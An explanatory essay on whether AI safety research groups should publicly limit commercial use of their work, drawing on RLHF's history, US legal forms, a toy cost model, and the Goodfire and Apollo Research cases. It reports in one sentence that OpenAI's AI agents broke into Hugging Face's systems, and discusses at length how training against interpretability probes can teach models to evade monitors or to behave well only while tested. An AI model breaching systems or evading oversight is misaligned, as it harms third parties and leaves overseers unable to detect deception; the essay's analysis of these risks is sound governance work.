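# Should a safety-focused research group publicly commit to limits on the commercial use of its research?

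## What a group can promise, and when a promise beats case-by-case judgement

AI safety research aims to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. It includes testing what dangerous things a model can do, studying what happens inside a trained model (interpretability), and looking for training methods that make a model do what people intend (alignment). A safety-focused research group is an organisation whose stated main purpose is this kind of research. It can have any legal form, and existing groups include charities and companies with investors.

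Safety-focused research groups need money, and others will often pay for their research. Possible buyers include frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A buyer may use the research to make its models safer, but may also use it to make them more capable or easier to sell, which some researchers think is dangerous in itself. A group can judge each sale, licence or grant as it comes up, or it can publicly promise to refuse some of them whatever the circumstances.

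### How safety research comes to have a price

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as alignment research and was later used in commercial chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, started from the difficulty of writing down what people want. For example, nobody knows how to write a scoring rule for a robot that scrambles an egg, and a robot that maximises a rough substitute may do something its designers never wanted.

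Their answer was to learn the score from people. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A program then fits a predicted score to those choices. If the predicted scores over the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the program assumes that the person prefers the first clip with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂),

so a clip that is one point ahead should win about 73% of the time. The system trains to raise its predicted score while new comparisons keep correcting the prediction. With human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, the researchers trained it on Atari games and simulated robots, and taught one robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human time. There was nothing here to sell.

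Five years later, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI already sold to other companies. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's outputs, and the team used both to retrain the model. The contractors preferred the retrained model's answers to the original's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a retrained model less than a hundredth of the original's size to the original's. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the user's text, retraining cut the rate of invented information from 41% to 21%.

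Those are safety results, and they are also things that customers pay for. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022)

OpenAI announced that the retrained models were now the default for its customers, and that this was the first time its alignment research had gone into a product. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT's training as the same method with slight differences in how staff collected the data.

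The researchers had a safety reason to want commercial success, because a safety method protects people only if developers use it. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a method with a high "alignment tax", meaning the performance a model loses when its developer makes it safer. But they also reported that a model which follows instructions better is easier to misuse. When told to be as biased as possible, the retrained models produced more toxic text than the originals. Most of the training prompts came from people using OpenAI's service, so the team was partly training the model towards whatever those people found valuable. The researchers gave the example of a customer who wants users to spend as long as possible on its platform, which may not be what the users want.

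People still dispute whether all this did more good than harm. In a LessWrong comment thread on RLHF's impact from early 2023, one critic guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of its success to RLHF. A researcher who had worked on RLHF replied that it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse directly with users, had made it much easier to try, and had released it when few people appreciated how far language models had come. He could accept the $10 billion figure if total investment was $200 to $500 billion, and guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought this money would speed up AI development several times more than average investment. Both were well informed but guessing after the fact, and a group deciding in 2017 would have had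 much less evidence.

### Five kinds of promise

A customer limit is a promise not to sell to a named class of buyers. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, declined to adopt one that would have excluded frontier developers. Anyone who can see the customer list can check whether a group is keeping such a promise, but the limit blocks harmless sales to the named buyers and still allows harmful sales to everyone else.

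A use limit is a promise that the research will not be used, or licensed, for named purposes. It addresses the actual worry more directly but is harder to police, because the use happens on the buyer's premises. How well the group can enforce it depends largely on how it hands over the research. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that a company which keeps a model on its own servers can restrict what customers do with it, watch for misuse and cut people off, whereas limiting harmful uses of an openly released model is difficult. But keeping that control also means that one company decides which uses to allow.

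With a funding limit, the group promises not to take money from named sources, or to take it only on stated terms. Such a limit matters most for independent evaluators, which test a developer's models or safety practices and may depend on that developer for income.

A firewall is a set of rules that separates a research team's staff, money, information or decisions from those of a commercial team. It leaves the group free to sell, but is meant to keep the prospect of a sale from influencing the research.

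Disclosure of intended use means telling contributors, funders and the public who will use the research and for what. It doesn't prohibit any use, but it lets people decline to take part if they are told in time. For example, OpenAI showed a recurring notice to users of the web page where it collected prompts, telling them that their data could be used to train further models.

RLHF shows how easily a group can pick the wrong kind of limit. A customer limit would not have restricted the method's commercial use, because it moved from a research team to a product team within one company, and because the researchers published it openly. A use limit or a firewall might have restricted it, but a strict firewall would have denied the researchers access to real customers' prompts, which Ouyang and colleagues considered one of the main scientific benefits of the project.

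### Legal forms, and who can go to court

A group's legal form determines what its directors must consider and who can sue them. In the United States, the main choices are a charity, a public benefit corporation and an ordinary company.

A charity must operate exclusively for exempt purposes, and none of its earnings may go to private shareholders or individuals, according to the IRS guide *Exemption requirements 501(c)(3) organizations*. It can still sell things if the revenue serves the charitable purpose. State attorneys general are the main enforcers. Most of them can pursue directors who breach their duties, dissolve the organisation, or agree a settlement that includes monitoring, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Charities Regulation 101*. In most states nobody else has standing to act on misused charitable funds or directors' breaches of duty, the National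 Association of Attorneys General (2021) reports. A donor who gave because of a customer limit would therefore usually have to persuade a state official to act. That official protects the charity's purpose, and a sale to a frontier developer may fit a purpose as broad as "making AI safe".

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its founding certificate. This sounds demanding, but the duty is weak in practice:

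- Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. A decision passes if it is informed, disinterested, and not one that no person of sound judgement would approve.
- Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance, or, in a listed company, with $2 million worth if that is less. An ordinary company has no such minimum for suits that stockholders bring on its behalf, as the open legal casebook H2O notes.
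- The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to stockholders, unless its certificate or bylaws require publication.

PBC status allows directors to turn down a profitable sale but does not require them to. The status is also not hard to drop. Since 2020, a majority of the outstanding shares has been enough to convert a PBC into an ordinary company, down from two-thirds, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020). A company can still write a higher threshold into its charter, as Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* points out. A founder who wants the purpose to outlast a change of investors has to add one.

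An ordinary company has no public purpose to balance against profit, so any limit has to come from something like a contract, a clause in the charter, or a board member with a special role. Apollo Research, a non-profit that became a company, has such board members, called "mission directors".

Any of these groups can also announce a promise, and an announcement can have some legal force. When seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023, the announcement contained no enforcement terms. But *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company for deception if it broke a public promise. The FTC itself has warned that a firm may be breaking the law if it reneges on its privacy commitments to users,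 and that a quiet, retroactive change of terms may count as deceptive. It is less clear that a consumer regulator would act on a promise about customers that was made to fellow researchers and donors.

California's SB 53 goes further by barring materially false or misleading statements about how a company is carrying out its published safety framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But a California Assembly analysis shows that the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and that the framework requirement covers only large frontier developers, so a small research group falls outside the requirement.

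### Five questions to ask of any promise

A promise by a research charity may not bind a company the charity later sets up, a firm that buys it, or a former employee who takes the ideas elsewhere.

It is hard to tell whether a vague promise has been kept. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so some companies may have kept their promises without showing it. The promises are at fault as well as the companies, because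 nobody had specified what evidence would count. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that are precise, fitted to the particular company, and open to public checking.

A court, regulator, board member, licensor or funder may be able to make a group keep its promise, but often no one can. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, found that frontier developers define safety, assess themselves against their own definition and interpret the results, with self-reporting as the only form of accountability.

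*Who can change it?* The same study found that companies revise these commitments unilaterally. If the managers who want a deal can also repeal the rule against it, the rule does little more than give them a reason to pause.

A group that keeps such a promise may lose revenue. It may also lose influence, since a supplier often gets to see and shape what its customer does. Outsiders can learn little from a promise that the group has kept without losing anything, because the group may never have had a reason to break it.

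### The case for binding oneself, and the case against

Even honest people tend to find reasons why a deal is acceptable when they stand to gain from it. A group that is short of money will judge a borderline buyer more leniently than it would have a year earlier, when it was well funded. A promise made in the earlier period protects against that later bias. It can also earn trust, because outsiders can see whether a group sells to frontier developers at all, but not how carefully it weighs each sale. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, adds that announcing good intentions makes follow-through more likely and may lead others to do the same.

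Against this, a flat ban gives up good sales along with bad ones, and the buyer may get the same thing elsewhere.

An invented example makes the trade-off exact. Suppose a group has built a tool that is unsafe with probability 0.4. Selling it does 20 units of good if it is safe, including whatever research the revenue funds, and 50 units of harm if it is unsafe. The group can tell which it has. It always sells a safe tool, but money sways it into selling an unsafe one with probability b. Judging case by case is then worth

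0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 50 × b = 12 − 20b.

A ban yields only the trust it earns, say 4 units, so it is better when 12 − 20b is less than 4, that is, when b is more than 0.4. A group that never gives in (b = 0) would be 8 units worse off with the ban. A group that always gives in (b = 1) would lose 8 units by selling, so the ban would leave it 12 units better off.

Now suppose there is an even chance that someone else would supply the buyer anyway. Half the good and half the harm would then happen regardless, so the group's own effect shrinks to 6 − 10b. The ban still adds 4 units of trust, so it is now the better choice when b is more than 0.2.

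This result is odd because "someone else will sell it to them" is normally an argument for selling. Here it favours the ban, since a rival can replace the group's product but not the trust the group earns. But the result assumes that a rival can replace everything else about the sale, and a rival cannot replace the revenue. Suppose 8 of the 20 units come from safety research that the revenue funds, and that a rival would fund none. A safe sale is then worth half of the other 12 units plus all 8, which is 14. An unsafe sale also brings in the revenue, so the original 50 units of harm must be 58 of damage less 8 of research, and the group's own share is 29 − 8 = 21. Case-by-case judgement is then worth 8.4 − 8.4b, and the ban is better only when b is above about 0.52. A group that cites a rival supplier as a reason for or against a ban should say what it thinks the rival would do with the money.

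It should also say when the rival would have a tool ready and what that tool would be like. In the LessWrong thread, another commenter argued that safety researchers' work on RLHF achieved nothing if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they would not have. The reply was that doing something earlier or differently has its own effects, and that most science and engineering matters in this way. That seems right, and it applies to harm as much as to good. If a rival would take two years to produce a worse tool, refusing a sale would still prevent some of the harm.

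The model has other gaps. The most serious is that the group does not know b, and the bias that makes b large also leads the group to underestimate it. A funder or a former employee may estimate it better. The model also assumes that staff recognise an unsafe tool when they see one. Honest mistakes add to the harm of selling, however well staff resist the money. The model assumes that the group keeps the ban, but a broken promise might lose the group far more trust than the 4 units the promise earned. Finally, the model covers a single sale and leaves out the value of the access to a frontier developer's models that a long relationship might bring.

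It also compares only two options, a ban and case-by-case judgement. A firewall that cut b from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the value of case-by-case judgement from 2 units to 10 in the original example, well above the ban. A group could also make a conditional promise. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises that if a model has some dangerous capability, it will delay the model until certain protections are in place. People who disagree about how soon the danger will come can still agree on the rule. A research group could adapt this by promising to sell only to buyers who meet a stated security standard, or only after an independent evaluator has passed the tool. For cases where acting alone would be costly and ineffective, AI Lab Watch suggests promising to act once every other frontier developer gives assurance that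 it will do the same, which directly addresses the problem of the rival supplier.

Somebody still has to decide whether the condition holds. The Carnegie primer acknowledges that the most informative tests of dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, that the practical ones are approximations, and that a model may show abilities in use that it did not show in testing. It suggests acting when a test shows that the danger is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived. In the invented example, if an outside test passes every safe tool but misses an unsafe one with probability m, selling whatever passes is worth 12 − 20m. The test improves on the group's own judgement only if m is smaller than b, and m may be close to b if the group chooses and pays its own tester.

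## Goodfire: a request to refuse frontier developers as customers

Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up that sells interpretability, published its research plan in February 2026. A critic on the forum LessWrong then asked how it could justify not promising to refuse frontier developers as customers. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, publicly explained why he would not make that promise. His reasons had an early test in November 2026, when Goodfire agreed to send researchers to work inside OpenAI.

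### The company and its plan

Goodfire began in mid-2024 with researchers from the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and has raised $207 million, according to BlueDot Impact's *Inside Goodfire*, a notice for a talk by one of Goodfire's founders. Goodfire announced a first round of $7 million led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed, and a $50 million round followed. The company announced another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, a post of 5 February 2026.

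Anthropic, a frontier developer, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, its first direct investment in another start-up, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news article that summarises reporting by the US technology publication The Information. That is less than half a per cent of the money Goodfire has raised, so it probably gives Anthropic little say. But a limit on customers alone would still have allowed Anthropic to be a part-owner.

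One of Goodfire's two lines of business is scientific discovery. Some models trained on scientific data seem to have learned facts that scientists don't know, and interpretability may be a way to extract them. Goodfire found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a model built by the company Prima Mente. Goodfire also works with the Arc Institute and the Mayo Clinic.

The other line is helping developers understand, debug and reshape their models, which Goodfire calls "intentional design". Some of this work doesn't involve frontier developers. Ai2, a non-profit that publishes its Olmo models and their training data, describes how Goodfire's researchers used that data to predict how training would change a model's behaviour. They found that one stage of training made Olmo worse at handling harmful requests, which developers know to test for. It also made Olmo more likely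 to write stories about "fart fishing", which nobody had thought to test for. The researchers could trace such changes to individual training examples.

McGrath set out the plan for intentional design in Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published the same day as the funding announcement. He complains that developers train by guesswork. They choose data, train the model, test it, adjust the data and try again, without seeing what the model is learning along the way. He wants them to steer what it learns during training.

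McGrath's example is a model that trains on sums worked out in pirate slang. The model gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate, because ordinary training doesn't select what the model learns from the text. Goodfire's tools split the change that a text would make to the model into parts and label each part in plain language. A developer could then keep the maths and drop the slang. McGrath concedes that there are easier ways to get rid of pirate talk, but his method could work on every example during training. A second AI model, rather than a person, could use written principles to decide what the first should learn from each example.

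Goodfire had already tried a simpler version. It used a probe, a small detector applied to the numbers inside a model as it processes text, to spot when a language model was making things up. It then rewarded the model for answers the probe classified as sound, and halved the rate of invented claims.

### How training can spoil a safety test

The objection to this plan starts from how a developer can check whether a model is safe. It can watch what the model does, but a capable model may recognise a test and behave well until the test is over. It can read the reasoning the model writes before answering, but if the developer has also trained that reasoning to look good, it may no longer reflect what drives the model. The developer can then use interpretability tools to examine the model's internals. Any signs of deception there are useful evidence because the model has not been trained to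 hide them.

That last step works only while the tools stay out of training. Suppose a probe detects deception and the developer penalises the model whenever the probe fires. The model could become honest, or it could keep deceiving but represent the deception in a way the probe doesn't detect. Both changes remove the penalty, and training has no built-in preference for the first. Afterwards the probe doesn't fire in either case, and there is no earlier stage to go back to. People on LessWrong call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

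This could be bad even if the training does some good. Suppose 20 of every 100 training runs produce a dangerous model, and a detector kept out of training catches 18 of the 20 and never flags a safe model. The developer shelves those 18. Of the 82 models that pass, 2 (about 2.4%) are dangerous.

Suppose the developer then trains against the detector. Ten of the 20 bad runs now produce safe models, and the other ten produce dangerous models that the detector passes. This halves the number of dangerous models, but all 100 models now pass and 10% of them are dangerous, so a model that passes is about four times as likely to be dangerous as before.

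A second detector that played no part in training could offset this harm. If it caught eight of the ten dangerous models, 2 of the 92 models that passed would be dangerous, or 2.2%. The developer would also have 90 safe models instead of 80, so training against the first detector would have been the better policy on both measures. If the second detector caught only seven, the figure would be 3.2%, which is worse than at the start. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many bad models the training really fixes and how well a new detector works on the rest. Nobody in the debate could supply either figure for a frontier model.

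### What defenders of the research reply

McGrath agrees that simply training a model not to trigger a probe fails, because the model learns to evade the probe. In Goodfire's method for reducing invented claims, the probe instead reads a frozen copy of the model, which training does not change. The model in training writes an answer, the frozen copy processes it, and the probe reads the copy. The trained model therefore can't change the probe's reading just by rearranging its own internals. It has to change what it writes, although it could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy.

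McGrath reports that this held up over billions of tokens of training (a token is a word or part of one). He also reports, to his surprise, that the same probe could still detect invented claims when Goodfire applied it to the trained model itself. This is real evidence against the idea that any training on internals ruins the tool. But making things up is a fairly simple fault, and a model gains little from concealing it. A model that deceived its developer to reach some goal might come under much more pressure to evade the probe, and we can infer little about that case from the hallucination result.

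An interpretability researcher who had worked on such methods, and who defended the field on LessWrong, was more worried about probes that the developer retrains during the run, say every 100 steps, than about fixed ones. Each time training shifts the model's internals so that the old probe no longer detects them, the new probe does, and training shifts them again. The likely result is a model that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, training shifts the internals away from that probe only, and researchers can probably train another afterwards that works. The researcher admitted that retraining the probe probably also makes the technique more effective, which would give developers a reason to do it.

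One commenter doubted the distinction, arguing that if a model's internals have shifted once and a new probe can still read them, the next round carries much the same risk as the last. The LessWrong critic who questioned McGrath worried instead that rewarding a model based on a probe's output might teach it to evade probes in general, whereas adjusting the model directly through one probe would mostly just disable that probe. The defender replied that somebody should test this experimentally.

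McGrath also proposes that developers use cheap tools during training, where every extra calculation costs money, and reserve slow, thorough ones for a single examination before release. He acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share assumptions about how models store information, so a model that learned to evade one might evade several. He calls all the solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run.

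The pirate example raises a separate problem. McGrath says that simply deleting the unwanted part of a change does not work, because the model finds another way to learn the same thing, and that Goodfire has algorithms that avoid this by "not fighting backprop" (backprop is the calculation used to work out how to change a model in training). The defender on LessWrong argued that this might work because training tends to take the easiest route, so if the model has an acceptable way to do well, the intervention only has to make the bad way slightly harder than the good one. A sceptic replied that selecting among the labelled parts of a change is safe only if the labels are complete and correct, and that otherwise the training pressure shifts to parts nobody has labelled or understood.

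Some of the defenders also questioned whether there is a working test to protect. The interpretability researcher thought that there was still no trustworthy lie detector, and that Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published safety assessments was experimental, with no release decision depending on it. The researcher also saw no reason in principle to treat internals differently from the imperfect measures of good behaviour that developers already train on. Another commenter gave the best answer, which was that a developer who has trained on behaviour can still check the reasoning, and one who has trained on the reasoning can still check the internals, but one who has trained on the internals has no further measure to check.

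Everyone in these discussions, including the critics, seemed to want more research, but they disagreed about what would happen to the results. The commenter who defended the last check feared that developers would assume a useful technique was harmless until somebody proved otherwise, as he thought they had when training on models' written reasoning. On that view, a company that develops such a technique to sell it is more dangerous than an academic who studies it. So the debate moved from the method to who Goodfire's customers would be.

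### McGrath's two assurances

McGrath assured the critic that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and helps to build its own successors. He called this a commitment and was surprised that he needed to make it. He also assured the critic that he would endorse interpretability-based training in a risky setting, such as a frontier training run, only if Goodfire found a strong solution to the problem of the spoiled test.

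The critic thanked him for the first assurance and called the second a substantial update, having thought that Goodfire meant to use these techniques almost at once, with frontier developers among its main targets. But to the critic, the first assurance seemed to imply a limit on customers. The critic said the leading AI companies had all openly stated that they aimed to build self-improving superintelligence within two or three years, and asked how Goodfire could serve them without working on it.

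McGrath replied that frontier developers were "highly unlikely" to be among its main customers, because commercially they were terrible ones:

- Any of them would want exclusive rights. Goodfire would then depend on a single buyer, and the deal would have to be enormous to be worth it.
- A developer facing a bill that large would have every reason to cut Goodfire out and do the work itself, and the work is close to what its own staff are best at.
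- The techniques that turn out to be good would probably require major changes to the developer's training system. Goodfire could hardly make those without revealing how its methods work, which would make it easier still to cut out.

He then gave three reasons for not promising to refuse frontier developers as customers. Goodfire might want to sell tools that monitor models in use, which he thought almost certainly benign. If it found a training method that met a very high standard, the method would be useless unless somebody used it on the models that mattered, though he admitted he had yet to work out how that would happen. There might also be techniques between these two that help with alignment and add only a small, bounded amount of capability, such as reducing invented claims or adjusting a model's behaviour in response to plain-language feedback.

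The second of these is a good argument against a customer limit. If frontier developers can't buy a safety method, it won't protect anyone from their models unless Goodfire gives it away. The argument about monitoring tools is weaker, because it would be easy to write an exception for them. The argument about techniques in between is worrying given the history of RLHF, which would have fitted McGrath's description well in 2017. The people selling a technique will also be the ones judging whether its gain in capability is small and bounded.

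His commercial reasons also seem inconsistent with his refusal. If frontier developers really were terrible customers, Goodfire would have given up little by promising to turn them away. He wanted to keep the option of selling to them in case the market or the science changed.

Neither assurance would be easy to enforce. McGrath made them in a comment thread, and the second concerns only what he would endorse, so it might not hold if he left or were outvoted. He did not say what would count as a strong solution or who outside Goodfire would judge it. A critic could not sue over either assurance, and Goodfire's stockholders would have little reason to, since most are investors who would gain from more sales.

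### The critic's rejoinders

The critic doubted that McGrath's commercial reasons would matter for long, because a frontier developer could start as a user or partner and then buy Goodfire. Buying it would remove most of the difficulties McGrath had listed, since the developer would have exclusive rights, no outside supplier to replace, and access to all of Goodfire's methods. The critic added that building a machine-learning business to sell to a frontier company had worked well for others. McGrath's published replies did not address this argument.

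The critic was also unsure about the third commercial reason, because a developer could add a probe's output to the later stages of training without rebuilding its whole system. People with relevant experience disagreed about how hard this would be. The interpretability researcher who defended the field first expected it to be a massive pain for a frontier developer, but later conceded that the simplest version would be only "fairly annoying". Another commenter thought it would take a few days' work.

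Investors who valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion presumably expected profits to match, and the critic could not see where these would come from if not from frontier training. Others suggested that the profits could come from scientific discoveries or from customers who train their own versions of open models, or that the investors were willing to gamble on an exciting field. One commenter guessed that training on internals was only one of several directions for Goodfire and not crucial to its profits, and McGrath confirmed this. The critic was unpersuaded, citing Goodfire's marketing and several people who had worked with the company or knew it well.

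Goodfire's funding announcement partly supports the critic. The company said it was beginning to put more effort into training and wanted partners "building high-stakes or frontier systems". It might have chosen a different phrase if it had ruled out frontier developers as customers, although the phrase could also cover systems from outside OpenAI and Google, such as a hospital's diagnostic model. Three weeks later, Goodfire published work on reading the internals of a model with a trillion parameters, the scale at which the largest developers operate.

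The critic's last reply was about trust. It said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and had in some cases required them to keep the agreement itself secret. This matters to any promise about customers, because staff would usually be the first to know if the company broke it. McGrath said that the point was fair and that Goodfire no longer had non-disparagement terms in its default paperwork, but that he did not think it appropriate to go into details. He accepted that this was a barrier to trust and hoped that the company's future actions would show that it could be trusted. He did not say whether Goodfire had released the people who had already signed. If it had not, the change protects only newer staff.

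### OpenAI's offer and Goodfire's work there

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and caused other security breaches. While OpenAI's staff tried to understand the breaches, its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. According to IT之家's account of the same report, a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. That price was over four times Goodfire's February valuation.

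The two companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's leaders reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine OpenAI's models from the inside, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Critics objected that OpenAI kept too much control over what the four could see. Unlike an ordinary inspector, Goodfire will have researchers working at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own platform to monitor training runs, debug them and improve alignment. According to OpenAI's description, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements.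 Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

The work centres on what Goodfire calls model forensics. Goodfire's researchers will get access to signals from inside OpenAI's models during training and look for known risks and odd behaviour that ordinary monitoring may miss. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called the terms the vaguest of the four and asked what "deep access" was supposed to mean. thezvi thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work but was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability.

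### Whether the assurances held

Judging by the public descriptions, Goodfire has kept the second assurance, which is easier to check than the first. McGrath said he would not endorse using interpretability to train a frontier model until somebody had dealt with the problem that such training can make interpretability unreliable as a test. Monitoring a training run doesn't create this problem. If Goodfire's researchers only read the model's internals and tell people what they find, the model isn't rewarded for avoiding detection by the probes, so the probes can still be used to test it.

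The distinction between checking a model with a probe and training against the probe is less clear than it looks, though. Suppose a Goodfire probe shows signs of deception halfway through a training run at OpenAI. The researchers change the training data and start again from an earlier point. The probe still fires, so they change something else, and they stop once it no longer fires. They haven't put the probe into the training process, but they have selected a model partly because it passes. This applies much weaker pressure than millions of automatic updates would, and it will usually do more good than harm. With enough repetition, however, it becomes a slow form of training against the probe, and "debugging" and "improving alignment" could both cover it.

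Goodfire also has the tools to go further. An MIT Technology Review article, quoted by the news aggregator PulseAugur, describes Silico, a Goodfire product that lets engineers look inside a model and adjust its parameters during training. An outsider would most want to know whether Goodfire uses anything like it at OpenAI, and McGrath's assurance did not oblige the company to disclose this.

Goodfire has kept its first assurance, that it is "not working on self-improving superintelligence", if the assurance covers only what Goodfire itself builds. It is not building such a system, and nothing suggests that it wants to. But the critic asked about helping companies that are. OpenAI's researchers will use Goodfire's findings to improve OpenAI's models, and a training run with fewer faults is likely to produce a model that is more capable as well as safer. McGrath could reasonably answer that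 OpenAI would train the model anyway and that it's better to have someone looking inside it. But that would make the assurance a much narrower promise than most readers would take it to be, and Goodfire could have avoided the ambiguity by saying whether work for others counted.

McGrath's forecast has held up less well than his assurances. He thought frontier developers were highly unlikely to be among Goodfire's main customers, but within the year Goodfire was working inside one of them and had reportedly turned down a very large sum because it hoped to sell to several. The forecast wasn't a promise, and one arrangement with OpenAI doesn't make OpenAI a main customer. Even so, anyone it reassured in February had reason to feel let down by November.

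Some of the reasoning behind the forecast was sound. He had said that a frontier developer would want exclusivity and that the deal would have to be enormous, and the reported offer fits both. But he seems to have underestimated how badly a developer might want outside help after a public failure. Goodfire may also have found a way to apply its methods without handing them over, by placing its own researchers inside OpenAI, although OpenAI's staff will presumably learn a lot from working beside them.

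### What a customer limit would have changed

If Goodfire had promised in February to refuse frontier developers, it could not have accepted the OpenAI work, which would have been a considerable loss. OpenAI had just seen its agents break into another company's systems and wanted help understanding why. Goodfire's method can find faults that nobody has thought to test for, as it did with Olmo, but it could study Olmo that way only because Ai2 publishes the training data. Outside researchers can study OpenAI's unreleased models that way only if OpenAI gives them access.

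The limit would probably have left OpenAI's training runs somewhat less well understood during a period when its models were causing damage. OpenAI might have found help elsewhere, since it has its own interpretability researchers and three other outside groups were about to start work. But none of those groups has Goodfire's task, and staff who answer to OpenAI's managers are a poor substitute for outside researchers.

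The limit would also have prevented some problems, or at least made them less likely. Goodfire would have no frontier customer to please when it decides whether a solution to the spoiled test is "strong". Its researchers would not be watching a frontier customer's training run, where the natural next request is to start steering it. They could also study the dangers of training on internals without a stake in the answer. This was the main concern of the critic, who wanted somebody to do that science but thought Goodfire's commercial focus made it the wrong group.

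A customer limit governs sales to outsiders, so it would not apply to a developer that bought Goodfire and had its own staff use the tools. A limit that doesn't cover ownership therefore leaves open the broadest form of access, and may even make a takeover more likely. A frontier developer that could not hire Goodfire could get its technology only by buying the company. Goodfire would also have less income of its own and a weaker case for telling investors to wait. It reportedly turned OpenAI down because of the prospect of selling to several AI developers, and a limit that ruled out the largest of them would have removed much of that reason.

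The sums involved are large enough to make most promises hard to keep. If the February valuation included the new money, the $150 million bought 12% of Goodfire. At a price of $5 billion, that stake would have been worth $600 million, a fourfold return in well under a year. Managers who wanted to refuse such an offer because of a forum comment would have struggled to justify it to their investors.

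To survive those talks, a promise would have to cover a change of ownership and be protected from removal by a simple majority of shareholders, such as through a charter clause with a high voting threshold or a special share that gives an outside body a veto. Investors would pay less for a company with such a clause, and Goodfire might have struggled to raise $150 million. The promise also wouldn't stop a developer from hiring people one at a time. During the talks, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata, who used to work at OpenAI, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

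A limit on use would have addressed the critics' worry better than a limit on customers. Goodfire could have promised that no customer may use its tools to reward or adjust a frontier model during training until an outside group has shown that new detectors still work on models trained this way. This promise would have supplied what McGrath's second assurance left out. It would have allowed the monitoring at OpenAI but ruled out the use that the critics feared most.

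Goodfire has set limits on use before. Its *Our approach to safety* describes the limits on Ember, a service that lets developers work directly with a model's internal features. Goodfire removed features linked to dangerous content, required safety researchers to apply for access to them, and filtered users' inputs and outputs. It could enforce those rules because it hosted the service, whereas OpenAI owns the models and computers involved in its own work with Goodfire. But Goodfire's researchers will be running its platform on site at OpenAI, so they are better placed than most suppliers to notice if someone connects a probe to the reward. Whether they could tell anyone outside would depend on their confidentiality terms with OpenAI and on what Goodfire's own paperwork now lets them say.

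## Apollo Research: a non-profit that became a company with a product team

Apollo Research, another of the four outside groups working inside OpenAI, studies whether AI models scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. It started in 2023 as a non-profit project. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and published what Apollo Research's *About Apollo* calls the first evidence that frontier models can scheme. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation with investors and plans for a product. It announced several safeguards for its mission but did not promise to refuse any class of customer.

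### The conversion

Until then Apollo had operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives donations and handles legal matters for a project without its own charitable status. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change mainly because demand for its research and tests was growing fast and it doubted that a non-profit could keep up. It also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it. The venture capital firm 50Y led a first round of investment, and investors offered more than Apollo wanted to raise. None of the investors it named is a frontier developer.

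Apollo said it had publicly discussed a possible conversion since its launch in 2023 and had been open about it with the foundations that funded it. Donors who disliked the idea could therefore have withheld their money, which they could not have done if they had learned of it only in 2026.

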